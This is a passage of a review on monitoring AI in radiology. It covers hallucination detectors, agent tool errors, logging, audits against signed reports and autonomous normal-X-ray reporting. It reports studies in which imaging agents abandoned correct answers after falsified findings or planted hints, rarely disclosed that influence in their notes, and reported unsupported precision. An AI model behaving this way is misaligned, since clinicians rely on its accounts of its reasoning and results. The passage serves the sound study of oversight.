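These error types can overlap. If the "lower lung" abnormality was really the consolidation reported in the wrong place, the draft has a wrong detail instead of an omission. An effusion reported on the wrong side can count as one wrong detail or as an invention plus an omission, so error rates from different studies may not be comparable. *HalluCXR* (2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, also grades severity, rating the wrong side for a real finding as moderate and an invented pneumothorax (air leaked around the lung) on a normal image as dangerous.

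### Counting how many drafts agree

RadFlag, the monitor that Zhang and colleagues built, works on the idea that a model will repeat a well-founded finding if it drafts the report again, while an invented one will come and go. It has four steps:

1. The drafting model writes the report that the radiologist would see.
2. It writes ten more drafts of the same X-ray with more randomness.
3. GPT-4 compares each sentence of the report with each of the ten drafts and counts how many support it fully or partly.
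4. The monitor flags the sentence if the count is below a threshold.

The randomness comes from a setting called temperature, T. The model divides each word's raw score by T before the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. If "left" has a score of 1 and "right" a score of 0, the model writes "left" almost always at T = 0.1, 88% of the time at T = 0.5 and 55% of the time at T = 5. The study used T = 0.1 for the report itself and 0.5 or 5 for the extra drafts, depending on the model. RadFlag needs no other access to the model, so it can monitor a black-box product if the vendor lets customers change the temperature.

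Here is a made-up case with five extra drafts, in which the monitor flags any sentence that two or fewer support.

| Sentence in the report | Drafts in support | Flag? | Truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The heart is mildly enlarged." | 5 | No | Mildly enlarged heart | Correct sentence left alone |
| "The right collarbone is fractured." | 1 | Yes | No fracture | Invented finding caught |
| "There is pneumonia in the left lower lobe." | 4 | No | No pneumonia | Invented finding missed |
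| "There is a small nodule in the right upper lobe." | 2 | Yes | Small nodule there | False alarm |
| "There is partial collapse at the right lung base." | 5 (3 say right, 2 say left) | No | Collapse at the left base | Wrong side missed |
| (no sentence) | – | – | Small pneumothorax | Omission missed |

The collapse gets full support because RadFlag counts a draft as supporting a finding even if the two differ, as long as they differ only in location, size or severity. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because the extra drafts often get small details wrong when the report has them right. But RadFlag also ignores these differences when the report is wrong.

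They tested RadFlag on 508 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, and used 300 of them to set the threshold. A method called conformal risk control keeps the expected share of sentences that are both correct and flagged below a limit, here 5%. For a drafting model called MedVersa this gave a threshold of 6, so the monitor flagged sentences with support from five or fewer of the ten drafts. These are the results on the other 208 reports:

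| MedVersa's sentence | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 147 | 375 | 522 |
| Right | 54 | 852 | 906 |
| Total | 201 | 1,227 | 1,428 |

Precision (positive predictive value) was 147/201, or 73%, and recall (sensitivity) was 147/522, or 28%. RaDialog's figures were similar, at 71% and 24%. With a 2% limit, the threshold for MedVersa fell to 4, which raised precision to 82% and cut recall to 16%.

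A sentence that RadFlag does not flag is only slightly more likely to be correct than an average one. MedVersa got 37% of all sentences wrong, and 31% of those RadFlag did not flag. As with any monitor, precision would fall if the monitored model made fewer errors. If 5% of sentences were wrong and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about one flag in five would be correct.

RadFlag did worst where a miss could matter most. It caught 38% of the wrong statements about tubes, lines and other devices, but 20% of those about the lungs and 13% of those about the pleura, the lining where an effusion or pneumothorax appears. (The paper's breakdown has two column headings swapped, as its totals show; these figures correct for that.)

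Zhang and colleagues chose test reports with few references to earlier scans, so the results provide little evidence about false claims of change over time. GPT-4 both scored the drafts and judged which sentences were wrong, and it agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences. Errors it makes in both roles could inflate the results.

Counting flags per report gave a cruder but perhaps more practical signal. The 57 reports with at least two flags had 4.2 wrong sentences on average, compared with 1.9 in the other 151. A hospital could discard those 57 drafts and have a radiologist write the reports instead, but the drafts it kept would still contain more than half of all the wrong sentences.

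### Detectors that read the model's internal state

A model's internal calculations can show signs of uncertainty about an invented finding even when the model repeats it in every draft. *ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a detector trained to find such signs in MedVersa. For each word MedVersa writes, its 16th layer produces 4,096 numbers. ReXTrust uses the numbers for all the words in a finding to compute a risk between 0 and 1 that the finding is a hallucination. Training required 1,923 X-ray studies with MedVersa's findings labelled as right or wrong.

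ReXTrust had an AUROC of 0.875 on 424 studies from other patients, compared with 0.800 for RadFlag on the same findings. Its AUROC was 0.896 on findings that call for treatment or follow-up, and it needs one draft instead of eleven. It was weak on statements about pneumothorax and tubes, even when its score was clearly high or low.

A hospital with a commercial product can't see these internal numbers, and a vendor can't simply move the detector to another model. Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, trained a version of ReXTrust on one drafting model, MAIRA-2, and tested it on another, CheXagent. It flagged none of CheXagent's wrong sentences, but its accuracy was still 80.5% because about four fifths of the sentences were right. The failure isn't surprising, because the two models' internal numbers don't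 have the same meaning, but it suggests that a vendor should retrain or at least retest such a detector whenever the model changes.

Thomas and colleagues then built a verifier that outperforms ReXTrust without access to the internals of the model that drafted the report. It is a small language model that reads the reason for the scan, how it was taken, any mention of earlier scans and the sentences of the draft in order. After each sentence, it estimates the probability that the sentence is correct.

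| Detector | What it needs | AUROC, MedVersa | AUROC, MAIRA-2 | AUROC after a move to CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | Ten extra drafts | 0.800 | | |
| ReXTrust | Internal numbers | 0.875 | 0.819 | 0.411 |
| Text verifier (larger version) | Draft and patient context | | 0.841 | 0.754 |

The text verifier doesn't take the X-ray as input. It can presumably learn which kinds of statement a drafting model usually gets right (such as the absence of a pneumothorax) and which it often gets wrong. This works on average, but two patients with the same history and the same draft will get the same scores, even if only one has the finding. Discarding the worst-scoring 10% of MAIRA-2's reports raised a measure of clinical accuracy for the rest only modestly, from 0.329 to 0.344.

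### Checking each sentence against the image

*Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes et al., 2025) describes a monitor that checks reports against the X-ray itself. It reduces each sentence of the report to a standard finding, such as "pulmonary edema, right lung". A separate network then uses the finding and the image to estimate whether the finding is real and to draw a box where it should be. The monitor also counts it as an error if the box doesn't match the location named in the report, so unlike RadFlag, it can catch a finding reported on the wrong side.

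To train the network, the team made 27 million false examples by reversing a finding, moving it or replacing it with another. The network told real from false findings with 90–94% accuracy on four collections. The 94% result came from a collection in which false examples outnumber real ones by about eleven to one. If the test portion had the same mix, a program that called everything false would have been nearly as accurate, at about 92%. Random swaps may also be easier to spot than the plausible errors of a drafting model.

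The team also ran the monitor on reports from seven drafting models and compared its error scores with scores from the reference annotations. The reported agreement is 0.997 out of 1. Recomputing it from the 28 published scores, each an average over all images for one model and collection, also gives 0.997. The figure therefore seems to show that the monitor can estimate how error-prone a drafting model is overall. It doesn't show how many individual wrong sentences the monitor catches, and the paper gives no precision or recall for those.

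*Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty* (2026) extends image checks to CT and MRI with 1,904 image–report pairs, though the hallucinations were again made on purpose. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (2026) hides the part of the image that a sentence refers to and tests whether the claim depends on it. If it doesn't, the method counts the sentence as a hallucination, even if it is true. *CheXPoT* (2026) checks a finished report against the image and corrects it.

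### Findings that no draft mentions

All these monitors score individual sentences in the report, so they cannot flag a finding the report omits, such as a pneumothorax.

Extra drafts could help catch some omissions, because a finding that appears in eight of ten drafts but not in the report is worth checking. RadFlag doesn't do this check, which wouldn't help anyway if no draft mentioned the finding. In that case RadFlag can even give false reassurance, because it treats a negative statement as supported unless a draft contradicts it. It does this because radiologists often leave out normal findings. If a patient has a pneumothorax that all ten drafts miss, the sentence "There is no pneumothorax" scores ten out of ten. An image check could still flag that sentence, because it makes a claim that can be tested against the image.

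Mahmood and colleagues leave omissions to future work. To catch a missing finding, a monitor has to start from the image instead of the text. A hospital could run an independent detector for a fixed list of conditions and flag any detected condition that the draft doesn't mention. A simpler method, a **completeness check**, checks whether the report covers each organ on a list. It would catch a report that doesn't mention the pleura, but not one that wrongly calls the pleura normal.

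*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes reports on chest CT scans. A vision-language model called CT-Chat first drafts the report. The agent then works through a nine-part checklist with ten tools, including a classifier for 18 conditions, programs that outline organs and fluid, and models that answer questions about the images. It adds each result to its notes, then rewrites the report.

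The rewritten reports were better than CT-Chat's drafts, mainly because they included findings that CT-Chat often missed. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 5.8 percentage points across the 18 conditions, from about 16% to 22%, which is still low. The classifier and CT-Chat also come from the same earlier project, so they may miss some of the same findings.

An independent detector also raises false alarms. If it checks for 18 conditions with 95% specificity for each, and its errors across conditions are independent, about 60% of patients with none of the conditions will get at least one flag (1 − 0.95¹⁸). A hospital would probably do better to check only for a few dangerous findings. Comparing the draft with the radiologist's signed report also reveals omissions, but only after the radiologist has read the scan.

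### How one wrong tool result spreads

An agent's report can match its notes and still be wrong if the notes contain a misleading measurement. Suppose an agent measures the heart on a chest X-ray taken from front to back at the bedside, where the heart looks larger than on a standard back-to-front film. It gets a heart-to-chest ratio of 0.54, above the usual limit of 0.50, so it reports an enlarged heart. The agent then finds a standard film from last year with a ratio of 0.48 and adds that the heart has grown. The arithmetic is correct, and a radiologist who sees only the text may well believe the report.

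*X-Ragent* (2026) blocks this error with a check before the measurement. A separate program identifies the view, and the agent receives measurements only if the image is a standard film. Other early steps could use the same kind of check. The review *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a wrong image series or a flawed outline can change a volume or dose estimate, and that misaligning two scans can change the assessment of a tumor's response.

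Imaging agents have made statements that their tool outputs or measurements didn't support. In one case from *Meissa* (2026), an agent used a tool to outline gastrointestinal tissue, and the tool returned an area of 121,312 pixels. The agent answered "yes" to a question whose correct answer was "no". For many requests, that tool outlines something whether or not the structure is in the image. In *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), an agent converted rough boxes on a screen into 3D coordinates and then reported lesion diameters in millimetres, which was more precise than the boxes could support.

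These failures don't trigger error messages because the tools run normally. The best figures on how often they happen come from outside medicine. *RSure-Agent* (2026) found that agents analysing satellite images got wrong results from their tools in 23% to 41% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. None of these wrong results came with an error message, and at least 82% carried through to later steps.

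Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested whether a false finding would make an agent abandon a correct answer. The agent answered a yes-or-no question from a medical image alone, then received a false finding and answered again. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the agent abandoned 15 of 18 correct answers after a false tool result. With Claude Opus 5, it abandoned 1 of 13. But when the same false finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, the Opus 5 agent abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers. The study has only 20 questions, and the attribution may not be the cause of the difference, because the sentence and the tool result reached the agent by different routes. The result is still worrying for agents that read old reports.

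Sampling several drafts is a poor defence here. If the monitor repeats only the writing step, every draft will use the same wrong measurement, and RadFlag will rate it as fully supported. The monitor would have to rerun the whole agent, including its tools, and even that would miss an error that a tool makes every time.

### What to log at each step

Finding the cause of a wrong sentence requires a record of each step that led to it. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose **MedLog**, a common format for such records. Each use of a model creates a record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts, the outputs, later outcomes and feedback.

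Two optional identifiers in the header matter most for agents. One is shared by all steps of the same run, and the other names the step that came before. With these, a hospital could trace "the heart has grown" back to a ratio, then to an outline of the heart, then to the choice of film. For an imaging agent, the failures above suggest recording at least this:

| Step | What to record | Error it could reveal |
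|---|---|---|
| Choose the images | Series, view and date | Bedside film treated as a standard one |
| Outline a structure | Tool version, request and saved outline | Outline of something that isn't there |
| Measure | Image used, coordinates, units and result | Precise size from a rough box |
| Compare with an earlier scan | Its identifier and the alignment | Wrong scan or bad alignment |
| Write | Draft, and the tool result behind each sentence | Sentence with no result behind it |

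MedLog stores an identifier for a large image instead of a copy, which keeps the records small. It opens a record when a model starts, so a run that crashes is still logged. However, the field for internal artifacts is optional, and a hospital may fill it only for a random sample of runs. If a harmful report comes from a run outside the sample, there may be no record of the steps that produced it.

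The agent's explanation can't replace the tool results. In Roy's pilot, the agents almost never mentioned that a false finding had contradicted their earlier answer. One agent described a normally curved diaphragm, then described the curve as lost after the false claim. Roschewitz and colleagues planted hints such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification" in the requests for 1,000 scans. When a hint changed RadAgent's answer, its notes or report acknowledged the hint at most 37% of the time. That was better than CT-Chat, which never acknowledged the hints, but a reviewer who relied on RadAgent's notes would still miss the cause in most of these cases.

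Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four hospital projects. None involved imaging reports, but MedLog did expose errors that staff couldn't see. For example, the records from an intensive-care alarm in Bern showed that the alarm's risk estimates fell as the latest blood tests grew older, even in patients who were about to deteriorate.

### Monitors on agents: what 2026 tests found

No published 2026 study appears to test a separate monitor on agents that interpret scans. The closest is a text-only simulation from the Charité hospital in Berlin, *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave six agents made-up patient records and had them document findings, prepare tumor board drafts and update follow-up recommendations. Some records contained a misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

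The team compared ordinary access controls with two kinds of monitor that could block an entry before the agent saved it. One used fixed rules, such as requiring a cited report to exist and be current. The other added a language model that compared the entry with the sources. In one run, a CT showed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs that nobody had passed on. The agent's summary of the CT also listed a different finding, from an earlier X-ray, as already communicated. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination, and the agent corrected the entry.

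| Safeguard | Runs with a high-severity error | Share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls only | 19.4% | – |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 36% (71 of 196) |
| Fixed rules and language model | 13.2% | 32% (191 of 595) |

The two monitors together prevented about a third of the serious errors. They also made 404 unnecessary blocks in 546 runs, or about 12 for each serious error avoided. These were a minor problem in the simulation because the agents revised the entry and tried again. They would be a much bigger problem if a radiologist had to review every block.

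Better results are possible when the fault lies in a tool rather than the content. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke the tools of agents that work with clinical records. The agents then failed 32% to 68% of the time on tasks they could otherwise do. A monitor that checked the tools' output raised the rate of safe success by 14 to 47 percentage points, depending on the model. Nobody seems to have tried this on imaging tools, whose outlines and measurements are harder to check than database entries.

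In the Charité study, the agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, whether or not they then made a serious error. More than half of the resulting false statements cited that document, so they had a real source and could pass every rule. Eminovic and colleagues also tried a larger language model as the checker on two agents, but it didn't reduce the errors further. They suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source. They also suggest having a person confirm the task before the agent closes it, since 55% of the serious errors arose when an agent reported its work complete.

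## Finding missed abnormalities after the fact: signed reports and sampled audits

Comparing an AI's output with the radiologist's signed report can reveal findings the AI missed, including those that sentence-by-sentence detectors can't flag. The result comes too late to help the radiologist, but the hospital can still call the patient back, and over months it learns how often the AI misses findings.

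The comparison has four steps:

1. The hospital stores the monitored model's output for every scan.
2. After the radiologist signs, a language model reads the report and converts it into fixed answers, such as "hemorrhage: yes, subdural".
3. Software compares these labels with the AI's output and lists the scans on which they differ.
4. An expert reviews the listed scans.

Only the review shows where the error occurred. The AI or the radiologist may have missed an abnormality or reported one that wasn't there, or the language model may have misread a correct report.

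*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared an AI's bleed detection results with the radiologists' reports on 4,946 head CTs from 2020. A neuroradiologist reviewed the scans where the two disagreed.

| Result | Scans |
|---|---|
| AI and report both found a bleed | 205 |
| They differed, and the AI had missed a bleed | 33 |
| They differed, and the report had missed a bleed | 29 |
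| They differed, and there was no bleed | 100 |
| Neither found a bleed | 4,579 |

Of the 267 known bleeds, the AI missed 12.4% and the reports missed 29 (10.9%). Without the review, a hospital that relied on its reports would have counted those 29 as false alarms by the AI.

Neither percentage counts bleeds that the AI and the radiologist both missed, because none of the 267 came from the 4,579 scans in the bottom row. The other figures give a rough estimate of how many there were. The AI found 205 of the 238 bleeds that the radiologists reported, or 86%. If it also found 86% of the ones they missed, its 29 extra bleeds imply about 34 in total, so both missed about 5. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the AI and the radiologists miss bleeds independently, but faint bleeds are hard for both, so the true number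 is probably higher.

### Errors in reading the reports

Language models can extract labels from radiology reports fairly accurately. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o got 98.6% of 61,488 labels right on reports of upper-limb X-rays. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's labels with the existing ones for 24,434 reports in a public chest CT collection. The two sets matched on 96.4% of labels, and a radiologist who reviewed 97 of the disagreements sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of them.

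When AI misses are rare, even a small error rate in the language model that labels the reports can produce more false misses than real ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head CTs show a bleed, and the detector finds 47 of them and correctly clears 95% of the other scans. If the language model mislabels 1.4% of the reports, it marks about 13 of the 950 scans without a bleed as having one. The detector cleared nearly all of those scans, so they look like misses. An expert who reviews the apparent misses will find 3 real ones among about 16. Without that review, the detector's measured sensitivity is 75% instead of 94%.

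*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from several language models to try to reduce such errors. The team monitored a commercial bleed detector from Viz.ai that had processed 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals between July 2024 and April 2025. Once a day, a script collected the new reports and passed each report's impression (its short summary) to eight open models that the team ran locally. If four or more found an acute bleed, the scan was labelled "bleed". GPT-4o labelled the same reports separately.

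Two radiologists then read 1,726 of the reports, covering every scan on which the vote and the detector disagreed and a small sample on which they agreed. They found 236 reports (14%) too vague or incomplete to settle whether there was a bleed, as when an impression reads only "no change". The vote was wrong on about 35% of the other 1,490. These extraction errors account for about 30% of all the reviewed reports, and real differences between detector and radiologist account for little more than half.

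Some of these errors had a simple cause. The prompt said only "intracranial", and the models often counted scalp swelling or scalp hematomas as bleeds. The voting rule also favors "bleed", because a tie of four votes to four counts as a bleed.

The detector's measured performance depends on the choice of labels. The last column below is calculated from the paper's rounded figures and the 1,469 scans the detector marked positive.

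| Source of the labels | Detector's sensitivity | Detector's positive predictive value | Hemorrhages "missed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three best models | 0.53 | 0.62 | about 810 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.51 | 0.59 | about 830 |
| Five or more of all nine | 0.50 | 0.71 | about 1,040 |
| Four or more of eight | 0.46 | 0.74 | about 1,280 |

The number of apparent misses varies by more than half, although the scans and the detector are the same in every row. A rough correction for the reports that the reviewers judged misread or vague gives a sensitivity of around 60%.

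Flanders and colleagues conclude that an ensemble is more reliable than a single model. Their main evidence is that the ensembles' labels matched the detector's answers better than GPT-4o's, with a correlation of up to 0.571 against 0.522. This doesn't show that the ensembles are more reliable, because the detector is what is being tested, and labels that repeated all its mistakes would match it perfectly.

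On the reports that the radiologists read, the eight-model vote did much worse than GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.56). That comparison is biased against the vote, since most of those reports were sampled because the vote had disagreed with the detector. Yamagishi's test avoided this bias by using 100 randomly chosen reports, and a majority vote of several models agreed best with a radiologist's labels. Voting may well help, but the Viz.ai study can't settle whether it does.

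*Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024) also used language models to read reports and measured a sensitivity of 92.2% for a bleed detector, close to the 93.6% in its FDA clearance. The gap between 92% and roughly 50% could come from differences in the products, the patients or the labels. Sensitivity was lowest in outpatients, at 87.4% for the bleed detector and 77.5% for a second product, which detects blood clots in the lungs, so overall sensitivity can obscure lower sensitivity in one patient group.

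The comparison misses some failures. Flanders and colleagues didn't record how many scans the detector failed to process, so their method would overlook a scan that never reached the detector. A fixed list of conditions also leaves gaps, because a finding outside the list can't produce a disagreement. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) expanded the list for chest X-rays from 13 kinds of abnormality to 76.

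If the AI writes whole reports, the software has to pair up findings phrased in different ways. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) extracts the findings from both reports, matches those that are clinically equivalent and grades each match on ten attributes. Every finding, matched or not, gets a verdict and a level of clinical significance. In its test of models that draft CT reports, most made more clinically significant errors than a template that called every scan normal. The models reported more unsupported findings than correct ones.

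*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) uses a small language model to look for errors in a report by checking its text against an image classifier's scores. The model was correct on 98.5% of test pairs, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules, but the researchers have not yet tested it on images paired with the reports written for those images.

### The Mosaic study of 237,905 exams

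In November 2026 Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced the largest comparison of this kind for AI-drafted reports. Mosaic, a subsidiary of the large US practice Radiology Partners, built the study's vision-language models in its AI lab, Cognita. The results come from a press release about what Mosaic calls ongoing internal research, so they are a company's claims about its own product.

The team ran the models on 237,905 old exams that radiologists had read without AI: 71,707 CTs, 100,000 chest X-rays and 66,198 X-rays of bones, joints and abdomens. For 50 conditions, they compared the AI draft with the original report. Panels of US board-certified radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases with a finding in the draft, the report or both. The reviewers didn't know which source a finding came from. This is a good design for judging disagreements, and the AI output couldn't have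 influenced the original reports.

The main result is an "enhanced detection rate" of about 40%, Mosaic's term for the additional findings that the AI identified and the experts confirmed. The release doesn't give the formula, but the rate is presumably the number of additional findings divided by the number that radiologists had reported, since the highest value, 109.6%, is too high to be a share of all findings. On that reading, the 73.4% for fractures on head CT means about 73 additional fractures for every 100 in the original reports. The 40% also seems to give each of the 50 conditions equal weight, whether it is a rare bone infection or a common lung nodule, because the averages for the three groups of exams combine to 39.7% when weighted by the number of conditions in each group.

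A made-up condition shows what the rate leaves out.

| | AI draft has the finding | AI draft lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Original report has it** | 80 | 20 |
| **Original report lacks it** | 40 | unknown |

The radiologists reported 100 findings and the AI added 40, so the enhanced detection rate is 40%. The AI missed 20 of the radiologists' findings, but the rate would still be 40% if it had missed 70. The rate also doesn't depend on how many cases both missed, which is unknown. If both missed 0, the radiologists found 71% of all cases and the AI found 86%. If both missed 60, the radiologists found 50% and the AI found 60%.

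Mosaic's review can't count the abnormalities that both the AI and the radiologist missed, because it covered only cases that one or both had flagged. It can show that the AI finds abnormalities radiologists overlook, but it can't measure the sensitivity of either. To estimate sensitivity, the panels would also have to read a random sample of exams that both had called clear.

An earlier study by Baylor College of Medicine and the Radiology Partners Research Institute had a narrower review. Carey reported in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* that the study used this language model to monitor Aidoc's bleed detector across 37 Radiology Partners practices. According to Flanders and colleagues, the team examined images and reports for 200 of the 13,569 scans the detector had marked positive. This sample is good for counting false alarms, but it contains none of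 the detector's misses.

Mosaic also reports that 91.2% of the AI's chest X-ray drafts had no errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. For bone, joint and abdominal X-rays, 3.7% of drafts had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of reports. For CT, it claims error rates "comparable to or lower than" the radiologists' but gives no numbers. If the reviewers rated only exams with a flagged finding, these rates also exclude abnormalities that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The release also doesn't include the number of extra findings that would have changed a patient's treatment.

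### When the radiologist saw the AI's answer first

In ordinary use, the radiologist often sees the AI's output before signing the report. This happened in the Viz.ai study, and Flanders and colleagues list it as a limitation. Statisticians call it **incorporation bias** when the test under evaluation influences the reference standard.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a bleed and the AI finds 900, so its true sensitivity is 90%. The radiologists report all 900. The measured sensitivity then depends on how many of the other 100 they find.

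| Bleeds the radiologists find among the AI's 100 misses | AI's measured sensitivity | Patients whose bleed nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90.9% | 10 |
| 50 | 94.7% | 50 |
| 0 | 100% | 100 |

The more radiologists rely on the AI, the better it scores against their signed reports and the more patients go undiagnosed. This comparison also counts a false alarm as correct if the radiologist accepts the invented finding.

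By 22 October 2026, Mosaic's models had drafted findings for nearly 8 million exams for radiologists to review, under a research protocol. The company tracks how often radiologists keep or change the drafted findings and how long they take to sign, partly to catch over-reliance. These measures are sensible to log but hard to interpret. If radiologists keep more of the findings or sign faster, the drafts may have improved or the radiologists may be checking less carefully. Mosaic reports average efficiency gains of more than 27% on CT and 31% on X-rays, and Jason Poff, its director of clinical AI, calls the early quality results encouraging. But the release includes no figures for how often radiologists kept or changed the drafted findings.

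A hospital can avoid the bias on a sample of scans by having some radiologists record their opinion before the AI's answer appears, or by sending signed cases to a second reader who sees neither the AI's answer nor the original report. Both methods take up radiologists' time, which the AI is meant to save.

### Normal chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some developers want AI to report normal chest X-rays by itself. A radiologist would then read only the X-rays that the AI doesn't clear, so the cleared ones would have no signed report to compare with the AI's result.

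*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) sets out the British debate. The case for autonomy is mostly about staffing. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging. If AI cleared the normal ones within minutes, those patients would stop worrying sooner and radiologists could get to suspected cancers faster. Human readers also make mistakes, so Nash and colleagues propose that the AI should match the standards set for people.

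They also list many objections. There is no agreed definition of "normal" for an older patient with chronic lung disease or one who has just had surgery. A report is also supposed to consider the reason for the scan. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT even if the X-ray is clear. Radiologists left with only difficult cases could tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees would see too few normal images to learn it. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

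UK radiation rules currently require a human to sign the report. The vendor Oxipit sells a product with European certification for automatic reporting. Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) interprets the rules less strictly, suggesting that concerns fade if a radiologist can sign off the automatic report and quality assurance is solid. But a signature without a fresh look at the image adds no independent opinion, so a monitor couldn't use the signed report as a reference standard.

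The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", though it adds that such AI could play a greater role in time and that large British trials are under way. It calls for the required evidence to rise with the AI's autonomy, and for one national system to monitor AI in use, partly so that vendors aren't "marking their own homework".

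A government-appointed commission went somewhat further in September. It recommended that new models start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and earn fuller authorization through their results (UK government, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). It also called for continuous monitoring and proposed that oversight of autonomous systems should "mirror" the assessment of healthcare professionals, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. The government had not yet officially responded when the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published these recommendations.

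For now, the NHS is buying AI that assists radiologists. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* promises chest X-ray tools as a "second pair of eyes" in every English hospital trust by 2029. About half the trusts already have them. There is much less evidence from live use of autonomous reporting, and Nash and colleagues give no error rate from routine use without a radiologist.

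The studies they cite report sensitivity above 99% and specificity between 28% and 67% when researchers set the threshold for autonomous use. Specificity is the share of normal X-rays that the AI clears, so it determines how much work the AI saves. Suppose half of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal. At 99% sensitivity, the AI wrongly clears 5 of them, along with 140 to 335 normal ones. Between 1.5% and 3.4% of its "normal" results are then wrong, although some of the missed abnormalities may be trivial. For only 1 in 1,000 "normal" results to be wrong, even the version that clears 335 normal X-rays would need a sensitivity of about 99.93%.

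### How many normal results to re-read

Nash and colleagues point out that the usual checks on radiologists' discrepancies disappear when no radiologist reports the scan. They also doubt that incident reports would be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices. They suggest having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

Random audits of imaging AI already exist. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) checked a bleed detector on randomly selected head CTs from 44 UK hospitals. The team came from the teleradiology company Medica and the AI vendor Qure.ai.

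The size of the audit depends on how rare the errors are. If a share p of the "normal" results is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Wrong "normal" results | X-rays to re-read |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

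The rule also gives an upper limit on the error rate when an audit finds no errors. If 3,000 re-read X-rays contain no error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Finding one error in 3,000 narrows the rate only to a wide range, because it is compatible with anything from about 1 in 540 to 1 in 118,000.

Detecting a change in the error rate takes more reading than finding one error. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the expected number of errors in a sample of 3,000 rises from 3 to 6. If the hospital raises an alarm at seven or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of audits when the rate hasn't changed, but it will catch the doubling only about 39% of the time.

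These figures assume that the second reader is always right. If radiologists spot only 80% of the abnormalities that the AI missed, the audit grows from about 3,000 X-rays to about 3,750. They will also call some healthy chests abnormal. At a rate of 1%, 3,000 X-rays produce about 30 false disagreements alongside 3 real errors, and someone has to tell them apart with another reading or a CT.

A hospital could find errors faster by auditing the X-rays the AI was least certain about, or those on which a second model disagrees, much as EMM does for head CTs. But the error rate in such a sample is higher than among all the X-rays, and the sample will rarely include errors that both models make confidently. At least part of the audit sample should therefore still be chosen at random.

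Reading 3,000 X-rays at a minute each takes a manageable 50 hours, but collecting them may be harder for a single hospital. If its AI clears 100 X-rays a day and radiologists re-read one in twenty, the audit takes 600 days, and the vendor may well have updated the product by then. The NHS takes more than 7 million chest X-rays a year. If AI cleared a quarter of them, a national audit could draw its 3,000 from a single day's X-rays, which is a practical argument for the shared monitoring system that the Royal College wants. But a pooled sample would contain only a few X-rays from each hospital, far too few to show that the AI had got worse at one of them.

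## Chest X-rays through COVID-19: detecting drift in a stream of scans

A single hospital may need more than a year to collect enough re-read X-rays for an audit, so it also needs a signal that doesn't depend on re-reading. It can check whether this month's scans still resemble those used to measure the AI's accuracy. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) describe a monitor that makes this comparison, called MMC+ (MMC stands for multi-modal concordance), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*. The team, from Microsoft and Massachusetts General Hospital, tested it on chest X-rays from before and during the Covid-19 pandemic.

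### One score for a month of X-rays

The team gathered 90,581 adult chest X-ray exams and split the images by date:

- **July to September 2019:** 12,478 images to train the monitored model, a network that looks for nine findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).
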